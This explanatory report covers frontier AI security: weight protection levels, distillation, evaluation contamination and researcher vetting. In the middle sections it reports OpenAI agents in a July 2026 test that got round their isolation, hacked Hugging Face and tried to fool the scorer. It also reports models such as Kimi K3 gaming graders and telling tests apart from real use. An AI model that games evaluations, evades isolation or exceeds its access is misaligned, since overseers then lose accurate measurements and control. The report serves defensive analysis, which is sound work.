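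In both cases, the company had already given copies to outsiders, so nobody had to break in. Nobody has publicly identified the person who leaked LLaMA, who may not have been a researcher. The LLaMA leak is still the closest recorded case to a loss of weights through research access. It came from giving out copies, the one form of access that no leading company needs to use for its most dangerous models.

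### RAND's five levels for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Its five security levels correspond to the five classes of attacker described earlier.

At level 1, a company encrypts the weights and controls who can open them. At level 2, it keeps them on servers rather than laptops and tracks every copy. RAND does not count insiders among the attackers that level 2 should stop, although it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At level 3, even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly, and no outside service has access to them. At level 4, the weights sit on separate machines with cables or other hardware that limit how much data can leave, perhaps to 5% of the file's size per year. At level 5, all copies except those serving customers sit on a completely isolated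 network. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5.

Level 3 also limits how many people get each kind of access. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights with capped output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Sella Nevo, the report's first author, explained the reason for such limits with an example in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). If a chief executive is 98% confident in each of 50 employees with full access, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With 20 employees, it rises to about 67%.

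The 98% is invented and people's decisions are not really independent, but the arithmetic explains why companies hesitate to add visitors to the list. They also know a visitor less well than someone who has worked for them for years. RAND's experts disagreed sharply over how many people should have access. Some thought weights could never be secure unless access was limited to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

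A spy trying to recruit one of these people can lie about their purpose as well as their identity. RAND gives the example of an employee who thinks AI progress should slow down. An intelligence service might tell that employee that a theft would help slow it. Many safety researchers hold the same view, so the approach could work on them too. A state could also work through an organisation. RAND describes investors or funders who seem harmless at first and later press for a collaboration that gives another institution legitimate access. A nonprofit that depends on a few grants might find that hard to refuse.

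### What the companies promise

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the protection it promised for model weights. Its main security standard at the time, ASL-3, covered criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees, among others. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It also excluded state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic.

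A "sophisticated" insider meant one who had lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access, largely regardless of skill. A visiting researcher with white-box access would probably have qualified immediately. People outside the company have argued over whether the term also covered staff at the cloud providers that run Claude. Excluding these insiders was at least candid, and a promise to stop them all would have been hard to believe.

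Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, centres on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and puts its notes on the old safety levels in an appendix. The 2025 exclusion is therefore best read as a record of what Anthropic promised then. The new policy also includes procedures for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports and giving them access, which makes some outside access part of the safety policy.

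OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI would not release a High model until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model would need safeguards even during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on a public forum, pointed out that a High rating led to security controls but that the company had not specified its response to a Critical one. On paper, the framework covered insiders, and Delaney and colleagues quote its aim of resisting "malicious actors (either internal or external)".

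The gap at the top became pressing in August 2026, when OpenAI said that its coming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The company was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). (Another of its documents, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a separate chapter on security risks.)

The other reason for the changes was an attack by OpenAI's own agents. During a security evaluation in July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, a term that usually means passwords and digital keys. There is no indication that they took weights, but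 an outside evaluator who tests a model like this has to guard against the model as well as spies. OpenAI has said it will give its testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk work.

Google DeepMind also treats models as possible insiders. According to Delaney and colleagues, the company's safety framework describes protections for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control.

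The law adds little detail. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out of the company's systems. California and New York require companies to explain how they manage the risks of using models internally and to follow their own plans, but neither state sets a minimum standard. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report their insider defences to regulators in confidence, because a public description could help a thief. That seems right, but the public then couldn't check those defences.

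The best public estimate of the security levels companies actually achieve is informal and old. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the co-leader of a task force on level 5, estimated that in May 2025 most frontier companies were at the end of level 2 and moving toward level 3, with some much lower. Companies may well have improved since then. If her estimate was right, many were only starting on level 3, the first level that deals with insiders, while their fellowships and outside testing were growing.

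### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can get some of a model's value without access to its weights. In distillation, it sends the model many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. An ordinary customer account is enough, and the answers to a million prompts take up only a few gigabytes.

The resulting model only imitates the original. The rival still needs a decent model of its own to start from, and the imitation picks up only the skills that the prompts drew out. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the original's abilities, including any that nobody thought to prompt for.

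In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own account records, which outsiders can't inspect, and the company has a commercial interest in limiting its competitors. Anthropic does not allege that anyone inside the company helped.

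Security flaws may make distillation cheaper. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a weakness in how OpenAI's systems shorten long conversations. Researchers at the security company Xint found that it let them move reasoning traces, the working a model produces before its answer, from one model to another. These traces are valuable training material because they show how to reach an answer as well as what it is. The researchers' demonstration of a possible route is not evidence that a Chinese company used it.

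For a developer that wants a cheaper chatbot, distillation is much easier than recruiting a fellow, which should make research networks less attractive to some thieves. Distillation doesn't help a state that wants a model's full hacking ability, since the company may block the answers needed to copy it.

Defences against distillation can also get in the way of safety research. At level 3, RAND recommends that companies watch for unusually large numbers of queries, attempts to get around safeguards and questions on dangerous subjects, and block what looks malicious. Legitimate safety research can involve all three behaviours. Companies can exempt approved research accounts from the blocks, but this gives attackers a reason to steal those accounts.

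### Studying weights without holding them

With remote execution, the researcher sends a program to the company, which runs it where the weights are stored and returns the results. The hard part is deciding which programs to allow.

The safest approach is to offer a short list of operations that security staff have checked, but unsafe operations can be hard to spot. Even a function that returns one chosen weight could expose the whole model if someone called it a trillion times. RAND warns that a researcher who can choose how a program calculates a score can extract weights when the program returns only that score.

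A more flexible approach is to allow any program but limit its output. RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights per year, or giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. These limits don't quite match for a one-terabyte model, since a single researcher using the full quota would take 1.2% in a year. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to copy the whole file, but 50 people working together, or one attacker who had broken into all 50 accounts, would need 20 months. They could take a quarter of the version stored at half a byte per weight in about ten weeks. The company therefore has to cap the total as well as each person's share.

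Output limits can also seriously restrict honest work. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). A full record of its internal activity takes two megabytes per token, so a limit of one gigabyte a month covers 500 tokens, or about a page of text. These figures are also invented, but they help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about limits. Some thought limits would be very useful and place almost no burden on users, while others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use. Researchers can avoid much of the harm by analysing the data on the company's servers and taking away only a summary, but they then have to know in advance what they are looking for.

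The isolated room avoids this problem because people can take out only what they remember or write down. However, it costs more, has few seats, is little use to a researcher in another country, and relies on guards to find every phone and memory stick.

Secure hardware could eventually remove some of these compromises. In confidential computing, a protected part of the chip holds the key to the weights and decrypts them only while it runs approved code, so even the people who operate the machine can't read them. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was an important next step, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical tampering. Gekker and colleagues propose dedicated hardware for weights in settings where these protected areas would not be secure enough, such as national security work. Their paper is a research agenda, so fellowship programs should not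 rely on such devices yet.

Requiring approved code also hinders exploratory research. Mara might change her experiment five times in an afternoon, and each security review could take a day.

She could avoid most of this by developing her method on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and sending the finished program to the company to run once on its own model. The company would return a table of a few kilobytes, and the weights would be about as safe as before she applied. But what she learned from the small open model might not hold for the large closed one.

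## What is lost when evaluation details leak

Evaluation details are harder to keep secret than model weights, because several people and organisations usually have copies of a test by the time anyone runs it. The damage from a leak depends on which part of the evaluation gets out.

### Four kinds of evaluation detail

Suppose Mara's project grows into a full evaluation of whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons. Her folder now holds four kinds of material.

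| What leaks | Who could use it | How long the harm lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers | Developers who want a better score, or who collect the questions by accident | Until someone writes new questions |
| Scoring rules and thresholds | Developers whose model is close to the line; AI agents that take the test | Until the evaluators change the rules |
| Unfixed weaknesses in a model or its safeguards | Criminals, spies and anyone else who can use the model | Until the company fixes them |
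| Dangerous technical content | Attackers, even those with no interest in AI | Hacking: until users install a fix. Biology: indefinitely |

Mara can rewrite a question in an afternoon, but a company won't want to change a threshold after putting it in its safety policy and comparing several models against it. Weaknesses can also last longer than the table suggests, because a company can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

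The last row would matter even if nobody used the test on a model again. *ExploitGym* (2026), a hacking test, contains 898 tasks built from real flaws in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the core of the Linux operating system. A worked solution to one of these tasks is an attack on that software. Software makers can at least issue updates to fix the flaws, but a correct laboratory method for growing a dangerous virus would keep working after it leaked.

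### One leaked question in five

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data, which makes the model's score misleading. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can truly solve 40% of them. Twenty questions leak, and the model memorises the answers. It gets all 20 right, plus 40% of the other 80, which is 32. Its score is 52%, which crosses a threshold of 50%.

A model with true ability *p* scores *p* + *f*(1 − *p*) when a share *f* of the questions has leaked, as long as the leaked questions are about as hard as the rest. For example, a model with a true ability of 40% scores 50% if one question in six has leaked.

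An inflated score on a hacking test makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so the company might delay the release or pay for safeguards that the model does not need. In a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, a high score is reassuring, and the company might release a model that refuses far less often than it seems to. An evaluator can recover the true figure only by knowing which 20 questions leaked and dropping them, which leaves 32 correct answers out of 80, or 40%.

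### How a leak can hide an ability

Developers can also use leaked questions to lower a model's score. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a 100-question hacking test, and its developer wants to avoid the expensive safeguards required at scores of 50% or higher. The developer trains it to fail the 20 leaked questions. It still solves 60% of the other 80, so the evaluator reports a score of 48%, just below the threshold.

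Developers could do this on purpose, but the practice has not been documented. There is more evidence that models adjust their own behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

LatchBio, a company that makes biology tests, had 2,544 records of runs by the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the model constantly referred to a "grader" in its reasoning, even where none existed. Kimi K3 was apparently trying to raise its score. But a model that can recognise a test could in principle also try to lower its score, and recognition is presumably easier if the test's wording was in its training data.

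### How much contamination changes scores

Researchers who find a test question in a model's training data usually can't tell how much it helped the model, because the model might have solved the question anyway. Singh (2026) avoided this problem in *LeakScale* by writing 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task offers four choices, and only a private fact determines which is right, so a model without that fact has to guess. Singh taught half of the facts to one copy of a model and the other half to a second copy, then compared the two on the same tasks.

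Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two models and two programming languages. Since guessing gives 25%, models that had reliably memorised between 4% and 14% of the leaked facts would be expected to show gains of this size. The perfect memorisation assumed in the worked example is therefore close to a worst case.

The gains were about as large when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and still 2.8 to 5.6 points when he restructured them. By contrast, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found that the gains from training on a test disappeared when they reworded its problems or changed the numbers. They trained small models on zero to 3,162 copies of a 5,000-problem maths test. Ten copies or fewer hardly helped, while about 100 copies suddenly raised scores to near the maximum.

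The difference is probably because Singh's models had learned a fact that stayed true after rewording, while the small models had memorized particular texts. Paraphrasing the questions may therefore not be enough to make a test valid again after its answer key has leaked.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four publicly available models from Chinese companies by giving each one questions from 20 well-known tests and letting it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same tests, with the correct answers, and once reproduced a typing error from the original. It leaked 96% of a programming test called HumanEval, 85% of a science test and 80% of GSM8K, a school maths test. DeepSeek's model leaked 9% of HumanEval and none of the science test.

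The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

This correction is too harsh to estimate true ability. In the worked example it would give the model 32% rather than 40%. ERNIE's corrected score on GSM8K was 17%, but only about 20% of the questions had not leaked, so it must have solved roughly 86% of those, not far below its original score of 91%. The questions certainly leaked, but the effect on the score is unclear, because the model may be good at school maths or may have memorised more questions than it wrote out.

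Leaks do not always change which model ranks first. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 older public models on four tests, first with the original questions and then with reworded ones. No model moved more than three places. They conclude that contamination had inflated these models' scores fairly evenly. They allow for an exception when one model has been exposed to much more of the tests than its rivals, and ERNIE looks like such a case.

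Their result is little reassurance to anyone who uses danger thresholds, which depend on a model's own score and not its rank. Xiao and Cheng also examined models that other researchers had deliberately trained on leaked tests, and found that scores were inflated by almost 19 points on average. If every model on a leaderboard gained that much, the order would stay the same, but several might cross a danger threshold.

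Scoring rules can leak as well. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an earlier check on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer tasks. In 9 of 63 cases, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules that were not in its instructions while it solved the task, compared with one case for its predecessor. These totals are approximate because another AI model did the counting. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task that involves writing a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, it gave the exact ranges that the grader checks for all four voices, although nobody had given it those ranges.

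These studies give a rough idea of the damage that could result if somebody passed a private test to a developer, though none of them traces the leaked material to a spy, an insider or a safety researcher. Most of the affected tests were public, and ordinary web crawling could have picked them up.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where researchers store datasets as well as models. The agents were taking the ExploitGym evaluation with their usual refusals reduced. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026).

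OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, which reached some private database records and repositories. Hugging Face blocked their access on 13 July.

OpenAI (2026) initially said that the models were looking for the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, confirms in a shorter summary that this was the most common aim in the models' written reasoning, though some looked for solutions to particular tasks.

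ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the test's target programs can't be broken in the intended way, so many agents had impossible tasks and started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers. But they had read the published paper and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, so hundreds of them spent days trying to get around that check. OpenAI had not set one up, and the agents could have passed by submitting the expected answers.

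It is hard to say whether more secrecy would have helped. The published paper misled the agents, which may have protected the test scores, but their uncertainty about the real scorer also drew them to Hugging Face. Removing the impossible tasks from the test would probably have helped more than either publishing or hiding the rules.

The incident involved no human spy, but *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) and Google DeepMind both treat AI models as possible insiders. The incident also matters to safety researchers who have never worked with OpenAI, because an evaluator who keeps secret questions in a private folder on a shared platform relies on that platform's security and may lose them in an attack unrelated to their work. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how much the agents compromised, so METR's report can't establish whether the agents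 saw anyone else's unpublished tests.

METR's finding about motive also has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many millions of tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. METR acknowledges that the model made errors and says it can't rule out deliberate deception by the model.

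Kimi K3 also left its test environment that summer, but it did not try to hack anything. Chivers noted in Semafor that the answers to its cybersecurity test were freely available online. Publishing the answers gives an agent less reason to break into a system to get them, but it also makes the score almost useless as a measure of the agent's skill.

### Private test sets

The obvious defence is to keep the questions secret. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using a public set of 500 programming problems that it had helped create. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce solutions or exact wording from some of the problems. OpenAI recommends writing more tests privately, as it did with GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. It admits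 that this takes a lot of resources.

A bigger problem is that outsiders cannot check a secret test. For the same article, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, mostly scoring that rejected correct solutions. The flawed problems, about 82 in all, make up at least 16% of the whole set, even though three experts had reviewed every problem before its release in 2024.

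Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar mistake in widely used scoring software. When they submitted the maths test's own reference solutions, the software marked only about 70% of them correct. Because the code was public, they could trace the error and help the developers fix it.

If a scoring error lowered a model's scores on a secret test, readers would probably mistake the low scores for a limit of the model. If the test measured a dangerous ability, the error would make the model look safer than it was. For a test used to decide whether a company may release a model, this seems a more serious risk than moderate contamination, because researchers have several ways to detect contamination but can't correct an error in a test they aren't allowed to read.

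Publishing only half of the questions, as Mara does, is a compromise. If she divides them at random, outsiders can look for mistakes in the public half and estimate how many are in the private half. She can also compare a model's scores on the two halves. If one public question in five has leaked into its training, a model that would otherwise solve 40% should score about 52% on the public half and 40% on the private one.

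She needs many questions for that comparison to work. With 100 in each half, chance could produce a gap of up to about 14 points, so a 12-point gap would not be enough to show a leak. With 500 in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points, so a 12-point gap would be strong evidence of one. A small nonprofit may struggle to write 1,000 good questions about hacking.

Evaluators can also write new questions for every round, which limits how long a leak is useful, but scores from different rounds are then no longer strictly comparable. They can instead let a few outside reviewers read the private half under a confidentiality agreement. Everyone else then has to trust the reviewers, and each reviewer is one more person who could leak the questions.

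### Marker strings

A marker string, or canary, is a unique run of characters that an author puts in every copy of a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. If a model reproduces the string, the author knows that the test was in its training data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes both uses, along with another method in which a question has several acceptable answers but the test counts only one.

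Suppose each question has two equally good answers, and Mara tosses a coin to decide which one earns the point. A model that has never seen her answer key has an expected score of at most 50%. A model that scores 70% on a long test has almost certainly seen the key. The coin tosses also add luck to every score, so she needs more questions to measure ability.

Marker strings are easy to add, and there is little reason to leave them out. But they work only if developers are honest and the string stays attached to the text. A thief will delete the string, and a colleague who pastes one question into a chat will probably not include it.

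### Staged disclosure and hazardous items

Evaluators who find a weakness can use staged disclosure, in which they tell the company that can fix it, give it time to do so, and then publish the details. OpenAI did this with a previously unknown flaw that its agents had exploited in another company's software during the July incident. On 21 July it said that it had informed the supplier, but did not name the product. It named the product a week later, and Willison (2026) noted that the supplier's release notes for a new version credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws.

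Delaying publication leaves users exposed to a danger they don't know about. It also gives the company some control over when bad news comes out, so evaluators should agree on a deadline before they start. Even then, the company may be unable to fix a weakness by the deadline without retraining the model, and the evaluators would have to choose between publishing details that help attackers and withholding them for longer. Meanwhile, the unpublished list of weaknesses has to be stored securely.

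Redactions create a similar problem, since readers can't tell whether a company removed a trade secret or something embarrassing. METR let OpenAI remove non-public information from METR's report on the July incident. METR then stated on the first page that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. Readers still have to take METR's word for this, but other evaluators could easily add a similar sentence to their reports.

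Dangerous technical content needs stricter handling because delaying publication won't make it safe. Mara could publish the design of her biology test and its harmless questions, and keep the few hazardous ones on an offline computer that only three named people can access. She should protect the model's answers the same way. A correct answer to a dangerous question is more useful to an attacker than the question, and people may overlook it in a folder of ordinary test results.

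With only three readers, an error in the answer key could go unnoticed for years, especially in a specialised area of biology where few people are qualified to spot it. Someone also has to decide whom to trust with the hazardous questions, and Mara might have to pass a background check to read part of her own test.

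## What vetting researchers catches and what it costs

A background check on a researcher can be anything from a call to their last employer to a government investigation of their money, travel and friends. Most vetting happens before someone starts work. Because direct evidence of spying is very rare, vetting usually looks for signs of risk, such as debt or foreign contacts, though most people with those signs are honest.

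### What organisations check today

Most technology companies use commercial background checks that typically cover only criminal records and past employment, according to Gekker and colleagues. These checks can expose an invented job, but they won't reveal a gambling debt or a friendship with an intelligence officer. They can also fail to establish who the applicant is. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote IT jobs in the United States.

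Fellowships mostly rely on work tests, interviews and references, and they have many more applicants than places. A single programme had 3,700 applicants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, and no nonprofit could investigate that many people.

American universities follow research security rules meant to protect research from foreign interference and theft. A presidential memorandum of January 2021, NSPM-33, requires researchers with federal funding to disclose their other jobs, affiliations and sources of support. Institutions that receive at least $50 million a year in federal research money must also run a security programme that covers travel, training, computer security and export controls. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federally funded projects.

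These rules depend on honest answers, which somebody has to check. Sternstein (2026) reports in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* that the Pentagon turned to AI for this work. Experts warned that AI could misunderstand research partnerships and so mask real espionage unless humans made the final judgement. The rules also apply only to federal funding, so they miss much of the safety field, which relies on private grants.

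Britain checks some foreign researchers through the visa system. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), postgraduate students and researchers in sensitive subjects, including doctoral research in AI, need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can start. The Guardian reported that the Foreign Office turned down 1,104 people under the scheme in 2022, compared with 128 in 2020. It doesn't publish its reasons in individual cases, so outsiders can't tell how many of those people posed a danger.

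| Check | What it examines | Whom it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard company check | Criminal record, past jobs | People with hidden debts or contacts |
| Fellowship selection | Work, interviews, references | Capable impostors with friendly referees |
| US research security rules | Declared jobs, funding and foreign programmes | Privately funded researchers, people who lie |
| ATAS | Past studies, planned research, funding | British citizens and nationals of exempt countries, including the United States and Australia |
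| Government security clearance | Finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental health treatment, social media | Well-prepared agents, people recruited later |

Few safety researchers need a security clearance, although some government posts require one. Britain's AI Security Institute has asked new staff to pass a basic government check and has preferred people who could also pass a counter-terrorism check.

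### Clearances for AI companies

Gekker and colleagues propose extending parts of the American clearance system to private AI companies. Staff who handle model weights or secret methods would undergo a government-supported investigation and be rechecked periodically and whenever their access changed. A lighter version would look only for particular risks, such as ties to foreign intelligence, and would not grant a formal clearance. The experts consulted for the paper ranked the idea tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not place it in their top ten for importance.

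The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies until 3 October to develop partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include help with vetting staff. The memorandum doesn't mention fellowships or nonprofit evaluators in this context, though some of them handle unpublished findings about the same companies' models.

Companies have a legal reason to want the government's help with vetting. In California, an employer that buys an investigative report on a candidate must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not be shown to the candidate. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information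 and send the company only a recommendation.

This would solve the company's problem but create one for the candidate, who could lose a job because of a mistake they weren't allowed to see. Any such system needs to let candidates appeal to someone who can read the file.

Clearances also take time. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that existing hiring and clearance procedures can't bring outside AI experts into government quickly enough in a national security crisis. AI may shorten the wait. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes an official who describes AI making "little tiny decisions" before a person sees the result. Vetting everybody is a worse idea than it sounds, and faster checks would make it more tempting.

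### Eight spies and 500 innocent people

Suppose foreign services have recruited ten of a field's 10,000 researchers. A check flags 80% of the recruited agents and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and the 80% is probably too high, since a competent service prepares its agents for the checks they will face.

The check finds eight of the ten agents. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 honest researchers, or about 500 people, so only about 1.6% of the people flagged (8 of 508) are agents. An organisation that dismissed everyone flagged would dismiss more than 60 honest people for each agent and still employ two agents.

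The chance that a flagged person is an agent depends mainly on how rare agents are. Let *b* be the share of agents in the group, *s* the share of agents the check catches, and *f* the share of honest people it wrongly flags. The chance is then *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is one in a thousand, even a small *f* produces many more false alarms than true ones.

Suppose an organisation checks only the 50 people who can run their own programs on a model's weights. Checking fewer people doesn't make the check more accurate, so if agents are as rare among these 50 as in the whole field, a flagged person still has only a 1.6% chance of being an agent. But a foreign service has good reason to concentrate on people with that access. If one of the 50 is an agent, the chance rises to about 25%.

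| Invented example | 10,000 researchers, ten agents | 50 with access, same rate of agents | 50 with access, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true alarms | 8 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Expected false alarms | 500 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance that a flagged person is an agent | 1.6% | 1.6% | 25% |
| Work, at 40 hours per flag | 20,300 hours | 100 hours | 130 hours |

The last row is perhaps the best argument for checking small groups. An investigator can look into three flags properly in a month, talk to the people concerned and clear most of those people. Looking into 508 flags would take one investigator more than ten years, so an organisation would be tempted to treat the flags as proof of guilt.

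If investigators put all 508 flagged people through a second check with the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first, about six agents and 25 honest people would still be flagged. The chance that a flagged person is an agent would rise to about 20%. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because an honest researcher's cousin in the Chinese army would probably worry both sets of investigators.

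A check that looks for foreign ties will also raise most of its false alarms about people who have them. Just Security cites the think tank MacroPolo's finding that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China. If the same were true of the 10,000 researchers and all 500 false alarms fell on that group, about one in eight of its members would be wrongly flagged.

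This arithmetic leaves out the benefit of deterrence. An intelligence service may not send a candidate with an obvious link to its government if it knows that somebody will check. Nobody knows how many people vetting deters this way.

### The China Initiative

The United States has already tried looking for spies among academics on a large scale. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft. One of its stated goals was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", including researchers in laboratories and universities.

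By December 2021, MIT Technology Review had identified 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had pleaded guilty or been found guilty. That share is low partly because some defendants lived abroad and never came to trial, so the charges are more informative. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets.

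In the academic cases, prosecutors mostly accused researchers of hiding links to China from funders, tax authorities or immigration officials. Vetting looks for undisclosed affiliations as a warning sign, but prosecutors treated the nondisclosure itself as the crime.

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to go on trial under the initiative. Prosecutors said he had defrauded NASA by concealing a part-time post at a Beijing university. An FBI agent admitted in court that he had used false information in the investigation, which included nearly two years of surveillance. The jury deadlocked in June 2021. A judge acquitted Hu that September, finding no evidence that he had meant to cheat NASA, which had received the research it paid for. Hu had lost his job by then, though the university later rehired him.

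Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021, and prosecutors accused him of failing to disclose Chinese affiliations in a grant application to the Department of Energy. They dropped all the charges a year later, after department officials said its forms had not required him to disclose the affiliations. Much of the Chinese money that prosecutors had publicly linked to Chen was for MIT.

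Other cases ended in convictions. In December 2021, a jury found that Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist born in the United States, had lied to investigators about his part in a Chinese talent programme and hidden income from a university in Wuhan. Song Guo Zheng, an Ohio State University professor, went to prison for lying on grant applications. Neither man was convicted of stealing secrets.

The effect extended far beyond the scientists in these cases. In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to do research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. An earlier survey by Lee and Li at the University of Arizona found that 42% of scientists of Chinese descent felt racially profiled by the government, compared with 9% of other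 scientists.

Frightened people may have been more willing to answer such surveys, and not everyone who considers leaving goes. Researchers at Stanford estimated that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75% after the initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The initiative was meant to keep American knowledge out of China, but it may have led some scientists who had that knowledge to move there. The pandemic, anti-Asian violence and better pay in China probably also contributed to the departures.

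Defenders of the initiative point to the size of the threat. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said in 2022 that the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology. Defenders can also cite the case of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who received a 20-year sentence for trying to steal aircraft engine secrets. Xu's side had invited an engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. Someone might approach a safety researcher in much the same way, so the department was right to worry about academic contacts. But it caught Xu by tracking him in particular, not by searching grant applications for omissions.

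The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he had found no evidence of racial bias in the prosecutors' decisions, but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. He promised closer supervision of academic cases. The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2024 to create a similar programme aimed at the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not pass it. In 2025, House appropriators also called for the initiative to be revived.

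Chen's case shows why an AI fellowship's form should ask about paid posts, funding and contracts during a stated period, and let people correct their answers without penalty. If the form asks "Do you have any foreign ties?", honest people will give very different answers, and some omissions will look suspicious later.

### Nationality, conduct and access

Excluding all foreigners would be simpler than investigating individuals. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to The Information, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American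 AI companies from frontier models, until the industry objected.

Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, in July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This group includes naturalised citizens and some Americans who studied abroad, so a ban on foreign nationals would affect fewer than 70%. It would still remove a large part of the workforce, and China would be glad to hire many of the excluded researchers.

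A ban on foreign nationals would be crude. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 researchers in the invented field are foreign nationals, including eight of the ten agents. A ban would stop the same eight agents as the 80% check, but it would exclude 3,992 honest people, whereas the check wrongly flagged 500. The foreign services could then recruit citizens instead.

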